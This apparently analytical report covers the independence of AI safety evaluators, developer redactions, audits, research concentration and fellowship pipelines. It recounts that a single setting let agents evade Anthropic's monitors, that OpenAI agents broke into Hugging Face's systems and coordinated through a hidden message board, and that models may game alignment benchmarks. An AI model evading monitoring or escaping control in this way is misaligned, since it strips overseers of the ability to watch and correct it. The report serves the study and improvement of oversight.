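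The developer has a strong position in a joint study because it can refuse to supply the models and controls what its employees may publish. OpenAI allowed its staff to publish an uncomfortable result about o3, but it had released the model in 2025, and by July 2026 the finding could do little harm to sales. Outsiders don't know how many studies of newer models developers have turned down.

### Contractors who supply human judgements

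Data contractors have much less control over their work than researchers do, although alignment training has relied heavily on contractors. They make the comparisons between model answers that RLHF depends on, write example answers for a model to imitate, and try to elicit harmful answers from it.

In OpenAI's early work on RLHF, the company decided what its contractors should judge. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. They first tested how closely applicants' judgements matched their own. The researchers wrote the instructions and changed them as the project went on. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.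 The contractors still had to exercise real judgement, as they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The researchers thanked contractors by name but did not list them as authors. This is normal in science, since the contractors did not choose the question, design the experiment or analyse the results. Contractors today often work through an intermediary and under confidentiality agreements, so they may not know which model they are helping to train and could not publish what they notice about it.

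Their working conditions can affect what a model learns. For the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed people who rated Google's models through a contractor, GlobalLogic. One said the time allowed for a task had soon fallen from 30 minutes to 15. A rater with less time to check facts is more likely to reward an answer that merely looks right, one of the failures alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

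Developers now give some of this work to AI. They make extensive use of their own models to grade other models during training, according to Charnock and colleagues. These graders can be fooled or systematically biased, and might even help the model being trained hide its faults. Replacing contractors with them means even fewer people outside the company see what its training rewards.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

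Evaluators have more freedom than contractors because they are supposed to reach their own conclusions. The largest test of this freedom so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

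Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". But METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other specialists might have read it differently, and they can't check. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, such as a benchmark score.

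METR did publish criticism of Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had concluded that a previous Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

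### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can find faults that even a large file of internal data might not reveal. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that these systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it was no longer monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed that bug within a day.

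The investigation at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days there but stayed for six, partly because they needed more complete records of what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The records were so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

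Anthropic's current arrangement is meant to be longer and broader. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-level access. The six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

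Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators may do | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Investigate a narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | See more information | No approval needed, subject to redactions |
| Third | Work with access like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access afterwards. Reserving full access for groups with a track record makes sense for a company worried about leaks, but the groups that most need to build a reputation are the ones that need the company's permission to publish.

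Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI over promised access shows why the terms of access matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on access rights before the work starts, including a way for evaluators to request more. A developer would have to explain any refusal. This process would have left a clear record of what Apollo asked for and why it did not get it, though it would not have made the two sides agree.

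### Hiring auditors before there are standards

Outside review will soon extend to more companies. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies made in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

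Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can audit the most important risks yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the test. An accountant can check a company's reported revenue against accepted rules, but no such rules exist for deciding whether a model is aligned. Cotra therefore wants evidence about risk to be public, so that many people can argue over it and develop standards.

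In the meantime, auditors can still check whether a company tested a model when it promised to, or whether it monitors the agents it claims to monitor. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

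### Control over publication

Developers and evaluators have argued most over what evaluators may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions and that its past evaluators control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

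The terms of outsourced work can differ greatly, even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR later wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under much stricter terms.

| METR's work | Developer's power over the report | Result |
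|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently, but not approve the report | Some supporting details removed |
| Review on misalignment, October | Could veto the report or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
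| Embedded team, from October | Can require narrowly defined redactions, but has no veto | In progress |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained few secrets worth removing. The November assessment drew on weeks of confidential data. Better access lets an evaluator reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers may see a smaller share of the evidence behind it. An embedded team will see even more confidential material, and how much of that evidence reaches readers will depend largely on how narrowly Anthropic interprets its right to redact.

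### Money, access and divided loyalties

An evaluator that is free to publish can still have reasons to go easy on the company it evaluates, most obviously payment. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work but said that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

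Whether Accenture depends on Anthropic is partly a question of scale. If Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could easily afford to lose the contract, but Faculty, whose staff would do the evaluating, is much smaller.

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a conflict of interest policy and discloses conflicts it can't remove. But losing free use of developers' models or access to their internal systems could hurt METR more than losing a fee would.

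METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on good relationships with companies affects its work. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that this reliance influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought they were fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or a customer might find these especially useful. METR still stood by its conclusions.

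The right to withdraw silently could distort the public record even if every published report were accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If companies withdraw from half of those 20 and none of the others, the public sees 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

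Shared funders create a less direct connection. METR's donors include UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences, which both also support the Alignment Project. Agreement between METR and UK AISI about a model's risks would be slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups. METR has also received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's rule against donations from developers' employees does not cover investors in those developers. There is no sign that Tallinn has influenced METR's findings, and Anthropic's investors may want a frank assessment of the company's risks.

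People also move between the organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt investigated OpenAI's agents as Redwood Research's chief scientist and is now listed on METR's staff page. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer one day might assess it too leniently, though former employees may know where to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. But Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to bar everyone who has ever worked for a developer, because too few people have the necessary skills.

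They also suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. Anthropic's security rules could make that review harder. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that a barrier separates the embedded team from the rest of METR. The developers have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave fewer people able to judge whether one company's safeguards are weaker than another's.

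The main reply to these worries is that evaluators would have little to evaluate without companies' cooperation. An outsider could have queried Claude for years without learning that one setting hid an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitors. METR offered companies the option of silent withdrawal to encourage them to join an untested process, and four took part. On this view, an evaluator that insisted on perfect independence from the start would never have been given access.

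That is a good argument for accepting imperfect terms in a pilot, but a weaker one for keeping them. A reader of METR's summary commented that METR needs the companies more than the companies need METR. Anthropic has since publicly promised to host evaluators, so it now needs at least one, but it can still choose which. In other industries, inspectors do not need an invitation. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and the largest American banks have government examiners on site all the time.

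Some governments have begun to require outside checks on AI companies too. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A covered company can't withdraw from scrutiny, but it still chooses the auditor and could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for all audits to make this harder. They also want a nonprofit body, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies, that could take away an auditor's accreditation.

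## Does concentration narrow the questions and viewpoints pursued?

Standard contracts and accredited auditors could protect an evaluator's conclusions, but they would hardly affect which questions researchers ask. A few developers own the best models, and one couple supplies more than half of the known philanthropic money. Their interests could narrow the field even if nobody suppressed a result.

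Researchers can differ in the topics they study (such as bias, interpretability and scheming), in their disciplines and assumptions about where the danger lies, and in their nationality, gender and background. These kinds of diversity don't always go together. For example, a hundred engineers in one city might cover twenty topics while all assuming that enough testing will show whether a model is safe. Researchers from fifty countries might all study jailbreaks because grants are available for that work.

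### Topics

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five AI companies and six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. This category is much broader than alignment and includes ordinary product failures. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half the credit for the paper and its citations.

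For generative AI research as a whole, the companies published less than the universities but had far more influence:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also published more papers. The true citation gap is probably wider, because the data left out OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations.

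The companies' most influential work was on alignment training and on testing models before release, and they largely left ethics and bias to academics. This doesn't necessarily narrow the field, since universities can cover what companies neglect, and they seem to have done so. Silva and Oduro found that AI ethics grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 at the ten conferences they studied, staying between 5% and 7% of all papers. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers.

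Universities can't easily make up for companies' neglect of what happens after a model's release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Just 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of those covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so the real numbers are likely higher. The universities' share was also low, which suggests that companies' priorities only partly explain the neglect.

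Academics also lack usage data. A developer can see how millions of people use its chatbot, while outsiders rely on press reports of incidents and a few old collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of usage data and giving accredited auditors more data under confidentiality agreements. Under their proposal, regulators could demand whatever data they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, since their records could otherwise help people sue them.

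Companies may study these problems without publishing the results, and some research may never start. Counting papers cannot detect this kind of narrowing. A former OpenAI employee told the AI publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. According to the account in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who expected a refusal had little reason to begin a project.

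Gaps in companies' research can also close within a couple of years. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three areas where the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to do so:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. Companies now do this work. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. In 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research did something similar when they taught versions of o3 what its graders supposedly wanted.
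- **Multi-agent safety** concerns what can go wrong when several AI systems interact. Companies now have a strong reason to study it, since OpenAI's escaped agents coordinated through a hidden message board. It remains a small subject at the main machine learning conferences.
- **Safety by design** means building systems whose safety can be established in advance, for instance by formal proof. This has probably changed least inside the companies. Much of the new effort comes from outside, including a group that a former OpenAI researcher helped to start.

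### Disciplines and assumptions

AI ethics researchers tend to start from harms that AI already causes, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, while safety researchers tend to ask what more capable systems might do. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how often each group takes up the other's concerns. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 safety groups and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

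| Type of engagement | What a typical paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not discuss the other field in any depth | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledges the other field but keeps to its own agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Looks for common problems while being open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

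Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. For example, a mathematician who proves a theorem about debates between AI systems has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring software. Co-authorship, which *Mind the Gap!* mapped across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, is better evidence that the fields are separate.

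Keeping safety and ethics research separate can even protect diversity of views. If the two communities merged, they might settle on one set of assumptions and make the same mistakes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept this and don't argue for a merger. They want joint work on problems both fields already study, such as how to make AI systems transparent and research on them reproducible. Without joint work, each group may spend years rediscovering what the other knows.

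The groups could also learn from each other's methods. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rely heavily on benchmarks and on the internal workings of models, and rarely use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. A researcher who interviewed nurses about a hospital chatbot might discover a failure that no benchmark covers.

#### Is the safety community too insular?

The Transformer article argues more broadly that people worried about catastrophic risks have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, and so avoid scrutiny from the rest of science. Many of them share donors, offices and homes in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write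 machine learning papers, or were too busy.

Transformer gives two examples of the harm this can do. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of AI scheming to ape-language experiments about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. People who already expect AI systems to scheme could make the same mistake, and reviewers who share their expectations might miss it.

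This criticism fits small specialities better than the whole field. Researchers with no visible link to the dedicated safety community now write most conference papers on safety. But in a small speciality such as scheming, there are few papers, and many of them share authors. Transformer's criticism of the circle around Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, is more striking because Transformer gets most of its funding from that donor.

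Readers of Transformer replied that the article was out of date. One pointed out that most fellows of the MATS training programme publish at a main conference, and another that programmes now advertise well beyond the movements where they used to recruit. The second reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison, since academics have their own fashions and university departments can be insular too.

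Insiders disagree with one another more than the criticism implies. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that insularity was also among the mistakes they most often attributed to their own community.

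Mechanistic interpretability is an example of how a research fashion can spread and end. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Explaining whole models is no longer the main aim at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have turned to more practical work. The field did change course, but it took several years, and two of the companies that had made the subject popular led the change. If other groups now follow them into practical interpretability, research could become just as concentrated around a new idea.

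#### An approach from cryptography

Outsiders sometimes start from a different assumption. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and by Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help start it. Its founders believe that testing is essential for finding faults but can't show that no important ones remain.

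Early designers of secret codes had this problem. They invented a code, waited for somebody to break it and then patched it. Modern cryptographers begin by defining a successful attack. In one definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The designers then prove that anyone who could do better could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. They no longer have to think of every possible attack, but they do have to be right that the problem is infeasible.

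RESI wants to do the same for AI, starting with precise definitions of safety. It also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For example, suppose one agent can read private files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read the files. Each may be safe on its own, but if they can talk to each other, they could leak the files.

The approach could fail because nobody finds a definition that captures what people want from an AI system, or because a proof relies on assumptions that don't hold for a real system. A benchmark would more likely fail because a model behaves well only during tests. Since the two approaches have different weaknesses, RESI could add more to the field than another testing group of similar quality. But RESI hasn't yet settled its working groups' topics, so its value is still mostly potential.

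### People and places

The main counts of safety researchers and papers record where people work, but not their gender or background. The best recent figures on geography come from a neighbouring subject, bias in AI. According to *Whose fairness?* (2026), researchers in the United States were first authors of 337 papers, or 48.7% of the total. China had 51, the United Kingdom 47 and Germany 39. The Gini coefficient across the 52 contributing countries was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means every country published equally and 1 means a single country published everything. South Asia, Africa and Latin America contributed very little.

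China's 51 papers are about 7% of the total. Yet the country produced nearly 36% of all AI publications in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The two studies cover different periods and collections of papers, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. The gap between them also can't establish how much alignment research Chinese groups do. The most widely used headcount of safety researchers leaves out many Chinese institutes, which makes the field look more American and British than it is.

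*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) also found the United States and China moving apart, after comparing three decades of co-authorship and citations with the levels expected by chance. The gap grew on both measures. Britain and Germany have grown closer only to the United States, and developing countries only to China. Similarly, Americans worked on 29 of the 79 bias papers with British authors but only 13 of the 60 with Chinese authors.

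If alignment research follows this pattern, a field centred on California and London will have weak links to China and to many poorer countries. Western researchers already use Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen3-32B in their experiments. They and the Chinese developers who know those models best could miss each other's relevant findings.

Open calls for proposals can reach beyond existing networks. The Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries, but the winners came from eight. Without a breakdown of applications by country, it is impossible to tell whether the selection favoured some countries or reflected where most applicants worked.

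There is even less evidence on gender. Transformer reported in April 2026 that women are rare in AI safety, particularly in technical roles, but gave no figures. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that a field without people like him could not know what would help them. His argument is stronger for work such as testing safeguards, where a team that speaks only English could easily overlook a failure in Hindi, than for proving theorems.

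Paper topics give some indirect support to Singh's concern. At the four machine learning conferences that publish most safety research, Silva and Oduro found that only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. Research on racial harm remained concentrated at three other conferences, where safety researchers seldom publish. The researchers' backgrounds may not be the cause of this gap, since they might choose the same topics because of funding, available data or what reviewers reward.

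### What happened when mice became easier to get

None of these comparisons can show that concentration narrows research. Companies may attract people who already prefer alignment training, and a topic may be popular because it is promising. Economists found a better test in biology, where a company suddenly relaxed its control over an important research tool.

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of genetically engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics licensing the mice had to report their progress every year, accept limits on sharing the mice and give DuPont a share of any resulting commercial revenue. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that largely removed these conditions for academics. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, could then supply the mice under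 a simple licence. Researchers could get mice made by another method, Knock-out, on easy terms both before and after the agreements.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared research on the affected and unaffected mice before and after the agreements. Each engineered mouse has an original paper describing it, which biologists normally cite when they use that mouse. The economists could therefore follow 2,171 mice through 432,083 citations. Leaving aside their adjustments for a paper's age and the calendar year, the calculation is

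effect = (affected mice, after / before) ÷ (unaffected mice, after / before) − 1

If citations to the affected mice rise by 4% while citations to the unaffected mice fall by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.04 ÷ 0.80 − 1, or 30%. The overall effect in the 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, the source of the detailed figures used here, is also 30%. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period to 43% later.

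The economists also checked whether the extra research came from new people and went in new directions. They counted an author, institution, keyword or journal as new if it had never before appeared among the papers citing that mouse.

| Feature of the citing papers | Change for new ones | Change for ones seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (borderline) |
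| Keyword | +26% | −7% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

If researchers had published more papers without varying their research more, the use of both new and old keywords should have risen. The use of old keywords did not rise, so the extra research probably went in new directions. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why. Researchers who already have a mouse can keep using it for familiar work, while a newcomer with an odd idea has to pay a lot before finding out whether it is any good.

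The agreements affected only 130 of the 2,171 mice. The economists also ran a stricter test, reported in Aghion's *Économie de la science* (2016), that allowed for possible existing differences in citation trends between affected and unaffected mice. In that test, citations by new senior authors rose by 12% at first and those by established ones by 3%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both then grew by about 5% a year relative to the unaffected mice. The study therefore gives firmer support to the idea that easier access brings more research than to the idea that it brings different research.

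#### From mice to models

AI developers control access to their models much as DuPont controlled access to its mice. Established evaluators can spare the effort to negotiate terms, but a small university group with an untested idea may not try. Easier access would probably help these newcomers most.

The freely available Knock-out mice also resemble open-weight models, since they were an alternative for anyone who couldn't use the restricted Cre-lox and Onco mice. Even so, easier access to the restricted mice increased research on them. By analogy, researchers would probably learn something from access to the leading closed models that they can't learn from open ones.

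The two kinds of mice suggest that different restrictions hold back different kinds of research. Biologists could already get many Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but risked a dispute with DuPont if they used them without a licence, especially for commercial work. After the agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic research journals. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get, and citations to them in basic journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied ones. AI developers that want more exploratory research should focus on letting people run experiments, while clearer rights to use the results may matter more for research close to a product.

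The analogy fails because a developer can't share copies of a model as safely as DuPont could share the mice. The Jackson Laboratory could breed and distribute the mice while DuPont kept its commercial rights. A developer that distributed a model's weights would give away its main product, perhaps to people who would remove the safeguards, and could never get the weights back. To keep control, it would have to host the model itself and let researchers experiment remotely. The researchers would also need a lot of computing power, whereas a biologist with a suitable laboratory could usually afford to keep a few more mice.

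Models also go out of date much faster. The largest effects in the mouse study appeared at least four years after the adjustment period, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. Newcomers with access to only one model would have little time to learn how to use it, so developers would need to offer access to each new generation.

Murray and colleagues found that researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, which eases the worry that sharing a tool discourages people from inventing new ones. But this is weak evidence about AI companies, which spend billions of dollars on their models and compete much more directly.

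### The case for concentration

Some concentration helps research. A team working close to a new model can try an idea on it immediately and ask the people who trained it about odd results. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in frontier AI research. Close networks also make hiring easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that he has to vet strangers who apply to his team but can just message people he already knows. Hiring this way saves time but favours people who already have connections.

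Researchers who share tests and models can also check one another's results. When several interpretability teams mapped the same model and got different answers, they revealed a weakness in the method. If each team had chosen its own model and question, the weakness might have taken longer to find. Someone counting topics would see this overlap as a lack of variety, even though science depends on replication.

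Spreading people too thinly can be worse than having them all follow a few ideas. Suppose a field has 60 researchers, and a team of ten has a 30% chance of solving its problem, while a team of two has a 1% chance because it can't build the necessary tools. If the chances are independent:

six teams of ten: 1 − 0.7^6 = 88% chance of at least one success

thirty teams of two: 1 − 0.99^30 = 26% chance of at least one success

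The field does better with six problems than with thirty. But if all six large teams rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance that any of them succeeds falls to 30%, barely above that of the thirty small teams. Concentrating people into large teams is therefore much safer than concentrating them on one set of ideas.

People who think misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe may also want to concentrate on that risk. The commentator Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement for AI safety could lose sight of existential risk as it tried to address everyone's concerns. He was writing about politics, but research funders face a similar choice, because money spent studying medical chatbots can't also pay for work on scheming. Strauss and colleagues would reply that deployed systems are already causing harm. Measuring the diversity of research can't settle this disagreement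 about which risks matter most.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) suggests that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and focus on judging whether research is sound and reproducible. Companies could then keep their large teams close to the models while academics tested the companies' conclusions. But the paper also observes that universities find it increasingly hard to reproduce or challenge work on proprietary models. Academics could test this work properly only if developers let them run their own experiments, including ones the developers would not have thought of.

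## How do new researchers enter, and what stops them?

Most newcomers enter alignment research in stages. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts dozens of programmes by how much experience they expect. Beginners can study alone, join a university group or enter a weekend research contest. Introductory courses come next, then a first project under a mentor, and finally competitive fellowships such as those at MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI. The boundaries are loose, and one reader objected that the post put a paid full-time programme at the same stage as part-time unpaid ones.

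A software engineer in Nairobi who wants to work on alignment could take a course from BlueDot Impact, which also gives grants, and then apply for a part-time remote project. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that these projects accept about 20% of applicants, compared with 3–10% at the selective full-time programmes. If she needed more technical training, she could apply to ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that pays for participants' travel, visas and accommodation. She could then apply for a fellowship, and after that look for a job, start a doctorate or found an organisation.

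### The main fellowships

MATS is the largest of the research fellowships. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026. Fellows in that cohort received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing and free housing.

Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They work mostly with open-weight models and public APIs, which let anyone's software query a model for a fee, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits and mentors but no access to internal systems. Its fellows can therefore build a benchmark or attack a released model, but they can't compare versions of a model saved during training, which its staff have done with Apollo Research. OpenAI's announcement promises a stipend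 but doesn't give the amount. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, a news aggregator's summary, puts it at $3,850 a week.

| Programme | Length | Latest intake | Pay | Computing and access | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | 126 offers from 2,203 applications | $19,200 in total | $24,000 in total | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
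| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month, mostly for public tools | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 5 months | No figures published | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month in credits, no internal access | First cohort ends in February 2027 |
| Astra (Berkeley) | 5 months | Not stated | $8,400 a month | Funded separately from pay | Not stated |
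| LASR Labs (London) | 13 weeks | 12 to 16 places | £15,000 in total | Office space and a small research team | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security |

Anthropic's acceptance rate and the terms for Astra and LASR Labs come from Larkin's directory, which reports the acceptance rate second-hand. The employment figures measure different things. MATS counts work anywhere in alignment, transparency and security, whereas Anthropic's 35% counts only fellows it hired itself and leaves out those who took safety jobs elsewhere. LASR Labs gives its 90% figure in recruitment posts and has not published a report to support it.

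### What happens to 1,000 applicants

If 1,000 people applied to MATS and fared as the summer 2026 applicants did, their numbers would fall as follows:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 |
| Pass the first screen | 904 |
| Reach a mentor's review | 365 |
| Appear on at least one mentor's ranked list | 86 |
| Receive an offer | 57 |
| Later work in the field | 43 |

The last row assumes that everyone accepts the offer and that the new fellows do as well as earlier ones, 75% of whom now work in the field. The second assumption may be optimistic, because more fellows are now competing for jobs. The 75% figure also does not distinguish permanent posts from temporary ones.

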